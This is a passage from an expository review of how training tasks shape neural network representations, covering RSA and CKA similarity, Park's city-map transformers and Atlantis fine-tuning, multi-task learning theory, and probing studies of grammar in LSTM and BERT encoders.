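When the layers are balanced, training removes the irrelevant direction completely. When g is 10, the two variances differ by only 1%, although the network has learned its task just as well. If the output layer starts with larger weights instead, the hidden layer still takes on the structure of the task. Dominé and colleagues conclude that layers with large starting weights stay task-agnostic, while layers with small starting weights become task-specific.

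If two networks start from the same large random weights and learn different tasks lazily, their hidden layers will look alike only because neither has moved far from its starting point. A researcher who saw only the high similarity score might conclude that both tasks demand the same structure. To avoid this mistake, the researcher can compare each network with its starting state and check that training changed the layer enough for a difference between tasks to appear.

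### How labels change representational similarity

Hermann and Lampinen also used RSA to compare whole representations, with five networks for each condition. For the Trifeature images, the scores between networks with the same training were:

| Networks compared | Mean RSA score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained on shape | 0.624 | 0.615 to 0.632 |
| Two untrained | 0.619 | 0.542 to 0.702 |
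| Two trained on texture | 0.408 | 0.394 to 0.420 |

Two networks trained on shape were no more alike than two untrained ones, and two trained on texture were much less alike. The seed baseline therefore depends on the task. A score of 0.4 between a shape network and a texture network would be well below the baseline for shape but about equal to the baseline for texture.

Networks trained on different features were less alike than networks trained on the same feature, and even less alike than a trained network and an untrained one. I think the second result arises because untrained networks pass on similar information from the same pixels and so have a good deal in common, not because training accomplished little.

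Training on shape and training on texture change this common starting point in different ways, so the two trained networks can differ more from each other than either does from the starting point. On that reading, much of what the networks share comes from the inputs and the architecture, while much of how they differ comes from the labels.

Texture was the hardest of the three features to decode before training, and hard features may allow more solutions. Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with two small networks that compute XOR. The first has one hidden unit for AND, which is active when both inputs are 1, and one for OR, which is active when at least one input is 1. In the second, each hidden unit responds to just one of the two input pairs for which the output is 1.

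| Inputs | First network (AND, OR) | Second network (only the first input is 1, only the second is 1) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first network gets the answer by subtracting AND from OR, and the second by adding the activations of its two units. Their outputs are identical, but the first network's activations are the same for the two inputs whose answer is 1, while the second's are the same for the two whose answer is 0. With Euclidean distances, the RSA score between them is about −0.79. Large networks probably contain a mixture of such solutions, which would explain why their scores are usually positive.

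Easy features can also hide hard ones in similarity scores. In the experiments with strings of zeros and ones, the researchers trained some networks to report both the easy and the hard feature through separate outputs. By RSA, these networks closely resembled those trained with a perfectly reliable easy feature, and CKA gave a similar pattern. The scores barely reflected the second task, even though the networks had learned to perform it.

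### Needed features with little variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) examined this last result in more detail in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to report several independent features, each through its own output, so the task required all of them. They mostly analysed networks that scored above 95% on new examples for every feature. They then predicted the activations from each feature, the reverse of what a probe does, to measure how much of the variance in the activations that feature explained.

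In their simplest experiment, the easy feature was the value of one input and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only around 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the results for neuroscientists. The easy feature's share kept growing while the network was learning the hard one.

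Learning order explained part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first. The variety of possible solutions also explained part of it, because a network may represent combinations of the four inputs without strongly representing the final answer. The gap disappeared only when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted the variance explained by every pattern of its four inputs. Frequency also mattered. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half.

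A feature could be important even if it accounted for only a small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answers about either feature, without affecting its answers about the other, by shifting the activations along that feature's direction. A smaller shift was enough for the hard feature. Both a feature that a network depends on and one that training has suppressed can therefore have very little influence on a similarity score. Probes and interventions can help to tell them apart.

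The later experiments also complicate the earlier finding that networks favour whichever feature is easiest to decode before training. When the researchers trained networks to report colour, texture and shape all at once, convolutional networks without shortcuts represented colour most strongly, as expected. ResNets represented shape most strongly, although they still learned colour first. With three objects in each image and only two answers per question, ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape. Some combinations of optimiser and dropout produced a slight preference for hard features in simple networks. Ease of learning is therefore an unreliable guide to which feature will dominate, though these results don't directly contradict those of 2020, which concerned decoding accuracy and networks trained on a single label.

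The problem with RSA, however, became clearer, because networks trained on several hard features could look more similar to networks trained only on easy ones than to others trained on exactly the same features. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some of the similarity that researchers find between different systems may come from easy features that all of them represent strongly. They also allow that it may reflect real constraints on what systems can learn.

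A different similarity measure may not solve the problem. Cosine distance gave results similar to those from Euclidean distance. Giving every direction equal weight regardless of its variance would add a lot of noise, because a network with two outputs uses at most two directions of its last hidden layer to produce them. Interventions are more informative, but researchers usually test only the features they have already thought of or found by other methods. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for the representations behind each part of it. This is easiest in small, synthetic experiments like theirs, where the researchers chose the features and know which ones the network has to compute.

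## The same cities trained with seven geometric tasks

In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the pixels contained shape, colour and texture, so some of each feature could reach the upper layers whether or not the labels required it. Park avoided this by giving cities random numbers as names, so that transformers could learn a city's location only from the answers to geometric questions about it. Changing the questions while keeping the cities fixed then shows how the training task affects the representation.

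That world consists of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Park placed them on a flat map, with ten times the longitude as x and ten times the latitude as y. Distances on this map therefore differ from distances over the globe, and two cities on either side of the date line are at opposite ends of the map.

The training text consists of statements about the map from seven geometric tasks. In the angle task, the line angle(c_2345,c_6789,c_123)=97 means that the three cities form an angle of 97 degrees. In the crossing task, cross(c_2345,c_6789;c_123,c_4567)=TRUE means that the segment joining the first two cities crosses the segment joining the other two.

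| Task | Cities in the question | Answer | Changes to the whole map that leave every answer the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 | Whole number | Shifting, rotating, mirroring |
| Perimeter | Several | Whole number | Shifting, rotating, mirroring |
| Angle | 3 | 0 to 180 degrees | Shifting, rotating, mirroring, rescaling |
| Triangle area | 3 | Whole number | Shifting, and any linear change that preserves areas |
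| Compass | 2 | One of 8 directions | Shifting, rescaling |
| Inside | 1, and a group | Whether the first city lies within the outline of the group | Shifting, any invertible linear change, viewing the map at a slant |
| Crossing | 4 | True or false | Shifting, any invertible linear change, viewing the map at a slant |

The last column follows from the geometry of each task. For example, rotating the map changes many compass directions but no distances. A linear probe can undo every change in the column except the slanted view, which is like a photograph of the map taken from one side. To answer all possible questions of any one kind, a network would therefore need nearly as much information as a full map contains, though it wouldn't have to hold that information in a form that a linear probe can read.

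The networks were small, with six layers and 128 activations at each position in the text. For each task, Park generated a million lines, and a network trained on one task went through them 42 times. In the distance task, a million lines cover at most about 8% of the pairs of cities, so memorising those pairs is not enough to do the task.

Park usually represented each city by the fifth layer's activations at the last digit of its number and at the punctuation mark that follows, 256 values in all. Park left out cities whose numbers begin with 0 because these formed separate clusters. Park suggests that because numerical answers never begin with 0, the network may use a leading zero as a sign that the digits are a name. If so, these clusters reflect the format of the text rather than the cities' locations.

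### One task at a time

By the end of training, six of the seven tasks, all but crossing, had produced representations from which a linear probe could predict the cities' coordinates with an R² of about 1.

Plots of the same activations looked quite different from task to task. Park made them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. The cities formed threads after training on distance, arcs after training on triangle area, and broad sheets after training on angle or perimeter. Compass training split them into separate clusters, and the inside task produced a diffuse cloud. These patterns were recognisable across three seeds.

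CKA, the similarity score from 0 to 1, also varied between tasks, averaging as low as 0.48 for some pairs in the fifth layer. The distance networks were less like the others in every layer that Park measured. However, networks trained on the same task with different seeds could also differ considerably, and three seeds give only a rough baseline for that variation. The evidence that the distance networks differ from the rest is therefore stronger than the evidence for smaller differences among the other tasks.

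A simple calculation shows how a probe can score almost perfectly on two networks whose CKA is only about 0.5. Suppose both networks contain the same map, and each also has features of its own that are unrelated to the map and to the other network's features. Their CKA is then

CKA = 1 / (1 + r²)

where r is the size of the table of dot products from a network's own features, divided by the size of the table from the map. If the two tables are equally large, r is 1 and the CKA is 0.5. A probe can still read the map perfectly from both networks, because it ignores the other features.

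The differences between tasks don't seem to come from stopping training too early. Park found that the arrangement of cities was essentially fixed within about the first 15% of training, even though the networks' answers kept improving after that. In the angle network, nearby cities first clustered together while the loss barely changed, and coordinates became easier to decode slightly before the answers improved.

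A network trained only on the crossing task stayed near chance accuracy, and the probe never found coordinates. But when Park trained a network on crossing together with any one of the other tasks, it learned both. Park speculates that the other task first organises the cities by position, and that the network can then use those positions to work out whether segments cross.

This failure shows that a task can demand a structure that training fails to produce. If crossing had been the only task in the study, a researcher might have concluded from the missing map that the task didn't need one. The failure also gave Park an unplanned control. The crossing network had the same architecture as the others, read the same kind of city numbers, and processed the same amount of text, but the same kind of probe found no map in it. The maps in the other six networks must therefore have come from what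 those networks learned.

### Networks with no task in common

Park next used *multi-task training*, in which one network learns several tasks at once with shared weights. The training text mixed the tasks, with one question on each line.

Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike than networks trained on one. Across seven task pairs, with three seeds each, the average fifth-layer CKA between networks trained on different pairs was always above 0.84. For networks trained on the same pair with different seeds, the average was at least 0.89. Changing the tasks therefore reduced similarity only slightly more than changing the seed.

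Some of those pairs shared a task, which could explain part of the similarity. To rule this out, Park compared only networks with completely different tasks, such as one trained on distance and angle with one trained on compass and perimeter. Using every possible combination gave 105 comparisons between two-task networks and 70 between three-task networks. Average CKA rose sharply from one task to two, then levelled off near 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. In layer 3 it was still rising at three tasks. The one-task average left out the crossing network, whose failure would have exaggerated the increase.

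The evidence for levelling off is limited because it comes from only two points, training on two tasks and training on three. There are only seven tasks in total, so any two sets of four would overlap.

Park attributes the increase to the variety of tasks, not just to the amount of data. Every network processed 42 million lines in total, and those trained on one task also reached high accuracy, except those trained on crossing. But each extra task added a million new lines, so three-task networks were trained on three million different lines, while one-task networks repeated the same million. Training networks on three million different lines of a single task would help separate the two explanations.

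The higher scores may mean that the map takes up more of the representation. In the calculation above, CKA rises from 0.5 to 0.85 when r falls from 1 to 0.42. This explanation fits a network trained on all seven tasks, in which PCA showed a recognisable world map without a probe. But the networks' other features could also have become more alike, and a CKA score cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

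### The Multitask Scaling Hypothesis

Park presents this result as partial evidence for the *Multitask Scaling Hypothesis*. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed this hypothesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* as one reason models trained on different data might come to represent the world similarly. They reason that every task and training example rules out some representations, so models that learn more tasks should have fewer possible solutions. They connect this to Cao and Yamins's earlier principle that hard goals have fewer solutions than easy ones.

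The first step is hard to dispute, because any representation good enough for both distance and area is good enough for distance, so adding area can only remove candidates. But it doesn't follow that networks trained on different tasks will converge. Adding area to distance narrows one set of candidates and adding compass to angle narrows another, and the two narrower sets could still share no candidates.

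More tasks also cannot remove the freedom that Braun and colleagues found in hidden layers, because later weights can undo an invertible change to a hidden layer however many outputs the network has. If networks arrive at the same geometry, it must be partly because training favours some adequate solutions over others. Comparing networks with no task in common therefore tests a stronger claim than that more tasks leave fewer adequate solutions, and Park's networks passed this test.

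The main limitation is that all seven tasks depend on the same two coordinates. The task sets have no task in common, but they are closely related. The three distances between three cities determine the triangle's perimeter, area and angles. The six distances between four cities determine whether two segments joining them cross. Only the compass task can't be solved from distances alone, because it requires knowing which way is north.

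The similarity between Park's networks may therefore show only that their tasks share a demand. It cannot show that networks would learn the map from any task, because in this world the answers are the only source of information about the map. A network trained to report a random category for each numbered city could not learn where the cities are. Park calls the evidence partial because the study used only one architecture and one kind of data, which is a separate limitation.

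### How two yes-or-no tasks can fix a position

Two other studies help explain why a shared demand can lead to a shared representation. Both use *latent variables*. Like the coordinates of Park's cities, these variables determine the data, but the network never receives them directly.

Suppose there are two latent variables with the values z = (2, 1). The first task asks on which side of a line through the origin z lies. The line's normal, the direction at right angles to it, is (1, 0). The signed distance from the line to z is the dot product of z with the normal:

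k<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) · (2, 1) = 2

This distance equals z<sub>1</sub> and contains no information about z<sub>2</sub>. The point (2, −5) lies at exactly the same distance. Now add a second task, whose line also passes through the origin but has the normal (1, 1)/√2:

k<sub>2</sub> = (2 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.121

The two distances together determine both coordinates, since z<sub>1</sub> = k<sub>1</sub> = 2 and z<sub>2</sub> = √2k<sub>2</sub> − k<sub>1</sub> = 3 − 2 = 1.

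The tasks require only a side, however, and if z is on the positive side of both lines, it could still be anywhere in a large wedge. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, show that noisy observations can force a network to represent the distances anyway. In their evidence-accumulation tasks, taken from neuroscience, a network receives a series of noisy observations of a hidden position and must report which side of each boundary the position is on. Positions near a boundary are harder to classify with confidence than those far away, so an accurate estimate of the probability contains information about distance.

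If each of t observations has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and their average is at signed distance k from the boundary, the correct probability of the positive side is

Φ(k√t / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the network has made one observation, which happened to be (2, 1), and σ is 2. The correct probabilities for the two tasks are then Φ(1) = 0.841 and Φ(1.061) = 0.856. Working backwards from these probabilities gives distances of 2 and 2.121, and so the position (2, 1). If σ were 0.2, both probabilities would equal 1 to twenty decimal places, and the distances would be almost impossible to recover. With no noise at all, the probabilities would contain no information about distance.

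For D latent variables, let each row of a matrix C be the normal of one boundary, with length 1, and let the vector b hold the boundaries' offsets from the origin. The average observation μ then satisfies

Cμ = k + b

Vafidis and colleagues prove that the network's internal state must encode μ under these conditions:

- The network is an optimal classifier, meaning that its outputs are the correct probabilities given everything it has observed.
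- There are at least D tasks, and their normals span all D dimensions, so C has full rank.
- The noise is greater than zero. The main proof uses independent Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction and assumes no prior knowledge of the position, but they extend it to several other kinds of noise.
- The network may receive the noisy observations in a scrambled form, but different observations must remain different after scrambling. In mathematical terms, the observation map is injective.

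If the outputs also pass through an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, a linear probe can approximately recover μ. They prove that separate variables occupy perpendicular directions only when the boundaries are random and there are many more tasks than variables. In the two-boundary example, C has full rank, but the directions that read out z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> from the two distances are about 125 degrees apart.

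The theorem guarantees that information is present in the hidden layer and roughly how a probe can read it, but it also leaves open whether two networks will have a high CKA. The state in the proof consists of the numbers that enter the final sigmoid. In an ordinary network these are weighted sums of hidden activations, so a variable that is linearly decodable from them is also linearly decodable from the hidden layer. The angles between variables can differ between the state and the hidden layer, because the output weights can compensate for a stretched or skewed hidden layer.

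Experiments with trained networks, which are never perfectly optimal, agreed well with the theory. For recurrent networks with two latent variables, Vafidis and colleagues fitted a linear probe to three quarters of the space and tested it on the held-out quarter. The median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the probe's training data covered the whole space. Performance was poor when there were fewer tasks than variables. Transformers did almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as variables. More noise during training improved a recurrent network's results on the held-out quarter but made its classifications less accurate.

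### From shared information to shared geometry

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, examine why training would make the shared variables prominent in a hidden layer. They call a representation abstract if a rule learned in one part of the latent space still works in another. For example, a classifier trained on round berries to separate red from blue should also work on long berries.

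Their networks pass activations forward through a series of layers and have no memory of earlier inputs. Each input depended on five latent variables, which another network had tangled into a representation with nearly 200 dimensions. Linear classifiers fitted in one region of this input space worked well there and badly elsewhere. The researchers then trained new networks to classify each input by which side it fell on of randomly placed flat boundaries in the five-dimensional latent space.

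After training on one task, the layer before the output collapsed onto a single dimension, which separated the two answers and lost most other information. With two tasks, two dimensions dominated the layer. The representation became abstract as the number of tasks passed the number of variables. Once there were eight tasks, classifiers fitted to half of the space exceeded 90% accuracy on the other half, and with nine, regressions exceeded an r² of 0.8.

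Johnston and Fusi explain this by the answers the network has to produce. P tasks require P answers for each input, but these are correlated because they all depend on the same D variables. For flat random boundaries, the answers vary mainly along min(P, D) directions, so ten tasks on five variables give ten answers that vary mostly along five directions. Gradient descent strengthens a component of the hidden layer with about the same number of dimensions. The derivation assumes a linear output layer, and the approximation improves as D grows. The argument makes an abstract representation likely but doesn't prove that one must form.

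The same idea can explain how networks with no task in common become more alike. Suppose a hidden layer contains nothing but the signed distances to P randomly oriented boundaries, in a two-dimensional space where positions vary equally in all directions. Using the formula for linear CKA, one can calculate the average score between two such layers that share no boundary:

| Boundaries per network | Average CKA |
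|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

When each network learns one boundary, each layer contains a single direction, and the directions in two networks are often far apart. When each network learns ten, each layer covers the whole space fairly evenly, so it matters less which ten it learned. The similarity scores rise even though the only things present are the two variables that every task uses. We should therefore expect a shared demand to produce rising similarity between networks trained on different tasks.

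Tasks that depend on the same variables do not always produce an abstract representation, however. Johnston and Fusi divided each of the five variables into two or three ranges, which cut the space into 32 or 243 cells, and assigned each cell a random category. These grid tasks depend entirely on the latent variables, but networks trained on them alone did not develop an abstract representation. The answer to one grid task hardly helps with another, so the tasks have no simple common structure. When Johnston and Fusi combined 15 tasks that used flat boundaries with more than 45 grid tasks, the representation remained strongly abstract. The common part of the flat-boundary tasks still dominated it, and the network added smaller components for the individual grid tasks.

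### How far the explanation fits the cities

Park's tasks are more like flat boundaries than random cells, because their answers mostly change in an orderly way as a city moves. However, a single flat boundary gives information about only one direction, so it takes several to fix a position. In Park's text, different lines of the same task compare a city with different cities, so a single task already constrains both coordinates. The R² scores show that the networks trained on one task were not missing half of the map. The theorem from Vafidis and colleagues also doesn't apply directly, because Park's tasks involve no observation noise and many of the answers are distances or angles.

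With more tasks, the networks mainly became more similar in how they arranged information that most of them already had. Johnston and Fusi's argument seems closer to explaining this. If two tasks both use the coordinates, training on both could strengthen the map relative to features that help with only one. That would raise CKA without improving the probe's score, which was already near its maximum. Park leaves open why multi-task training makes the map so prominent. A direct test would measure how much variance the map explains as tasks are added.

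How tasks are combined can matter too. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two tasks one at a time, with a signal indicating which to perform. One task depended on the difference between two variables and the other on their sum. The network developed a separate mechanism for each task, and a probe could no longer recover both variables. Park's networks also receive a signal, the task name at the start of each line, but changing that name had a negligible effect on the city representations. The results probably differ because each of Park's tasks needs both coordinates, whereas the recurrent network needed only the sum or the difference at any one time.

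Tasks can also share a representation without being answered together. In one version of their experiment, Johnston and Fusi gave the network the answer to only one task for each training example. Abstract representations still formed, but it took 14 tasks, up from nine, for regressions to exceed an r² of 0.8.

### Adding Atlantis to the map

Park's last experiments tested whether a network that represents old cities on a common map would also put new cities on it. Park invented 100 cities, called them Atlantis, and placed them in the Atlantic Ocean around 35° north and 35° west. The network trained on all seven tasks had never seen these cities' numbers. Park then *fine-tuned* it (continued training it on new data) with 100,000 lines that each mentioned at least one Atlantis city. A smaller number of lines about old cities helped the network retain what it had learned.

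If the network uses the same representation of a city's position for all seven tasks, learning about Atlantis through one task should let it use the new cities in the others. Fine-tuning on angles improved its answers to questions about Atlantis across all the tasks, but fine-tuning on distances improved only its answers about distances.

The data gave the network enough information to place Atlantis on the map. Distances to three landmarks that are not in a line are enough to fix a position, and the data included about a thousand examples for each new city. The network still learned to answer the distance questions in some other way.

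Park also fine-tuned the network on each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks. When a pair included distance, the network often did worse than it did after fine-tuning on the better of the two tasks alone, even though the two kinds of data never contradict each other. Adding distance examples therefore damaged learning that would otherwise have transferred to other tasks.

Although the old cities shared a clear map, fine-tuning did not always add new cities to it. Park fitted a linear probe to the representations of 4,000 old cities and used it to predict the positions of the Atlantis cities. The predictions were fairly close to the true positions after fine-tuning on angle and compass, but failed completely after fine-tuning on distance and perimeter. Across the 21 task pairs, errors were nearly ten times as large when the pair included distance.

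When Park included Atlantis in the original training, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others, so there is nothing inherently difficult about a cluster of cities in the ocean. A wider network with about four times as many parameters also generalised poorly after fine-tuning on pairs that included distance, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the cause.

Park suggests that fine-tuning on distance changes the network in directions that neither PCA nor the probe reveals, and that the other tasks do not use. The earlier one-task networks offer some support. Pairs of tasks with a higher CKA when trained separately tended to transfer more knowledge about Atlantis, even though the fine-tuned network had learned all seven tasks together. But Park acknowledges that this is a correlation, and the mechanism remains unknown. Distance was also the only task that clearly differed from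 the others in the one-task comparisons, so the harm could come from something particular to distance questions rather than from low similarity in general.

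## Grammar in sentence encoders when the task changes or stops needing it

Park's cities had random numbers for names, so the inputs contained no geography. The words in a sentence, however, do carry grammatical information. "The" is almost always a determiner and "walked" is usually past tense, so a network that only keeps track of the words it has read also keeps a good deal of grammar. Finding grammar in a network trained on text therefore doesn't show how much of it the training task added.

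Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, trained similar networks on the same kind of text with different tasks. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, kept the task the same but chose training sentences so that a grammatical property could not help with it. Both mainly studied LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a list of activations after each word. Transformers have since largely replaced LSTMs.

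### Four tasks on the same text

Zhang and Bowman took their sentences from a collection of English news text, part of it with German translations. They trained encoders of the same size on four tasks:

- In language modelling, the network predicts the next word. Zhang and Bowman trained one model to read forwards and another to read backwards, then joined their activations.
- In translation, the network turns the English sentence into German.
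- In skip-thought, it produces a neighbouring sentence from the same text.
- In autoencoding, it reproduces the sentence it has just read.

*Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (Antonello, Vo and colleagues, 2021) compared 100 representations from ready-made networks and word vectors. In language models and translation models, the representations changed in similar ways from layer to layer, starting near the vectors for the current word. But the networks also differed in architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the task.

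After training the encoders, Zhang and Bowman froze them and trained probes with one hidden layer on newspaper text. The probes predicted each word's part-of-speech tag, out of 45 possible tags, and its supertag, out of 1,327. There are more supertags because they also specify how a word combines with its neighbours. In "she was running the office", for example, the supertag for "running" shows that the verb takes an object on its right.

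The table gives accuracy for the better of the two recurrent layers in each network trained on 5 million sentences. The translation, skip-thought and autoencoding encoders had versions with and without attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on individual input words, and the table shows the better version of each. The last row gives the accuracy of assigning each word its most frequent label in the probe's training data, which requires no network.

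| Training task | Parts of speech, all probe data | Parts of speech, 1% of probe data | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% of probe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, both directions | 96.6% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.0% |
| Translation | 96.0% | 92.9% | 92.2% | 81.2% |
| Skip-thought | 94.3% | 86.0% | 88.6% | 75.1% |
| Autoencoding | 92.1% | 81.1% | 83.7% | 68.7% |
| None (random weights) | 93.8% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 62.0% |
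| Most frequent label for each word | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |

Supervision doesn't explain the ranking of the trained networks, because translation, the only task with targets from outside the input, came second, while the self-supervised tasks came first, third and fourth. The tasks' demands explain it better. A network can predict the next word more accurately if it represents which kinds of word can come next, but to reproduce a sentence it needs only the words and their order. The autoencoders reproduced sentences almost perfectly, yet when the probe was trained on all its data, grammar was harder to decode from them than from an untrained encoder.

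Language modelling's lead over translation is less certain. It is only 0.6 and 0.4 points with all the probe data, and the published results don't show how much the trained networks' scores vary across random seeds. The lead appeared at both training set sizes where the two tasks can be compared, and language models trained on 1 million sentences beat translation encoders trained on 5 million. But the language models had a target for every word they read, and the probes also label every word, which Zhang and Bowman acknowledge may have favoured the language models.

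### Why the untrained encoder scores so well

With more text, the best language models reached 97.0% on parts of speech and 93.1% on supertags, only about 3 and 8 points above the untrained encoder. With 1% of the probe data, a few hundred sentences, the untrained encoder fell below every trained one and the word-frequency baseline.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising combinations of words. For example, "run" is a noun in "a run" and a verb in "they run". If a probe can recover both the current word and the previous one from an encoder's activations, then with enough examples it can learn the right label for each combination without learning anything general about nouns. With few examples, most combinations in the test sentences are new to the probe, so memorising fails.

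To test the idea, they trained probes to identify a word a fixed number of steps away from the one the encoder had just read. The possible answers were about a thousand words of moderate frequency. The probes did better on the untrained encoders than on any of the trained ones. Training had made neighbouring words harder to identify but grammatical labels easier to decode, so the trained encoders' advantage in grammar must come from something other than retaining neighbouring words. Hewitt and Liang later found much the same pattern in the layers of ELMo.

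The concern applies to newer models too. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may rely mainly on word identity and predict the category as a by-product. A simple check is to train the probe on less data, since it needs fewer examples when the representation groups words by category.

In untrained and most trained networks, parts of speech were easier to decode from the first layer than from the second, so this difference is an effect of architecture. A researcher who looked only at trained networks might have thought that they had learned to process simple grammar first.

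A comparison between training tasks can also go wrong if one network has access to words that another does not. A forward-only language model trained on 63 million sentences scored 84.9% on supertags with all the probe data, slightly less than the untrained encoder. A supertag often depends on the words that follow, which the untrained encoder had access to because it read the sentence in both directions. With 1% of the probe data, the forward model was well ahead of the untrained encoder, at 76.2%.

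### Transformers with arbitrary targets

Alajrami and Aletras (2022) later made a similar comparison with transformers in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*. They trained versions of BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once, on the same books and Wikipedia articles. They replaced BERT's usual task, filling in hidden words, with four others, some of which seem to have little to do with language. They then probed each network for the tense of the main verb and for whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural.

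| Training target | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden word | 88.5% | 87.4% | 83.8% |
| Which words the researchers had shuffled or replaced | 87.8% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| First character of the hidden word | 86.0% | 88.9% | 86.4% |
| Sum of the hidden word's character codes, modulo 5 | 88.7% | 89.1% | 84.7% |
| A random label from 0 to 4 | 72.1% | 74.3% | 70.3% |
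| None (figures from an earlier study) | 63.8% | 67.4% | 63.7% |

Alajrami and Aletras conclude that the data and the size of the model may matter more than the objective. But the similar scores of the first four objectives don't show that the task made little difference, because these tasks share a demand, even though a person would not think of them all as linguistic. To guess the first character of a hidden word, a network has to work out from the context which words are likely, just as it does when predicting the word itself. The sum of the character codes looks meaningless, but it also depends on the hidden word.

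Random labels are a better control, because nothing in the sentence helps to predict them. In the large network, tense was 16 points less decodable after training on random labels than after ordinary training. But in two smaller versions of BERT, the gap almost disappeared. A medium-sized network trained on random labels scored 86.1% on tense, compared with 85.9% for one trained to fill in hidden words.

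The results for the smaller networks are hard to interpret because the untrained figures cover only the large network. Most of the 86.1% could have been present before training. Training on noise may also have harmed the large network unusually badly. After further training on GLUE, a collection of standard language tests, it averaged 56.4, while the medium-sized network averaged 69.3. The large network's low probe scores may therefore reflect general damage as well as the absence of a useful target.

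In a setup closer to current practice, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) trained transformers of equal size either to fill in hidden words or to predict the next word, then fine-tuned them on other tasks. At 210 million parameters, the networks trained on hidden words scored between 78.0% and 79.7% on a test of inference between sentences, against 74.6% for next-word prediction. The two kinds of network were about equal at judging whether reviews were positive or negative. These scores measure how useful each network was as a starting point. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the scores don't show what grammar the representations contained beforehand.

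### Training data in which tense never varies

Ravichander and colleagues asked whether grammar can still be decoded when the task doesn't require it. They used natural language inference, in which a network takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their data came from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs.

They kept only the pairs in which both sentences had a past-tense main verb, which made tense useless for the task. They made similar control datasets in which every subject or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

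The sentence encoders were three variants of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions, and a simpler model that adds up the word vectors. The table covers the LSTM variant that averages its activations over the sentence. The inference test for both versions of this variant used pairs in which the property was fixed.

| Fixed property | Training pairs | Inference accuracy, ordinary data | Inference accuracy, control dataset | Probe accuracy, ordinary data | Probe accuracy, control dataset |
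|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 69,652 | 63.53% | 65.08% | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Singular subject | 102,452 | 64.24% | 66.76% | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| Singular object | 43,178 | 66.23% | 67.08% | 76.11% | 75.48% |

The researchers trained the probes on separate sentences in which the property did vary, so guessing would score 50%. They also used different relevant words in the probes' training and test data, so memorising them would not help.

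Across all four encoders and three properties, removing the need for a property lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Accuracy fell slightly in ten of the twelve comparisons, so there may be a small real effect, but the results do not report the variation across seeds needed to judge it. Probes could clearly reach about 80% accuracy even when the property was not useful for inference.

The control datasets were not perfectly uniform. The researchers identified tense and number with automatic rules that agreed with the probing data's labels 88% to 89% of the time, so some sentences probably had the wrong value. The rules also applied only to the main clause, so verbs elsewhere could have any tense. The networks may therefore have seen some useful variation, though much less than in ordinary data.

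Fixing a property also does less to remove it than one might expect. Take the linear network from earlier, y = W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>x, and subtract the average from each input. Without the assumption that the inputs are whitened, gradient descent changes the first layer in proportion to

W<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup>(Σ − W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>C)

where C records how the inputs vary together and Σ how they vary with the targets. If tense corresponds to an input direction u and every training sentence has the same tense, the inputs never vary along u. Then Cu and Σu are both zero, and so is the change in W<sub>1</sub>u, the hidden layer's response to tense. Training neither strengthens nor weakens it.

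In Hermann and Lampinen's images, by contrast, the irrelevant features varied, so they could cause errors that training reduced. LSTMs are not linear, but the same reasoning suggests that a control dataset mostly preserves whatever response to tense the encoder had at the start. The dataset is therefore a good test of whether a property must be useful to be decodable, but a weaker test of whether a network would discard a useless property that kept changing.

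### Grammar inherited from word vectors

All these encoders started from GloVe vectors, static word vectors that earlier researchers had fitted to a large body of text. Ravichander and colleagues suspected that much of the grammar came from these vectors. They trained more networks on all of MultiNLI, starting some from GloVe and others from random word vectors, and let training adjust the vectors in both cases.

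For the encoder that adds up its word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 83.74% with GloVe to 60.14% with random vectors, losing about 70% of its margin over chance (50%). The averaged LSTM's accuracy fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. Accuracy on subject number depended less on GloVe, falling from 76.91% to 67.01% for the encoder that adds up its word vectors.

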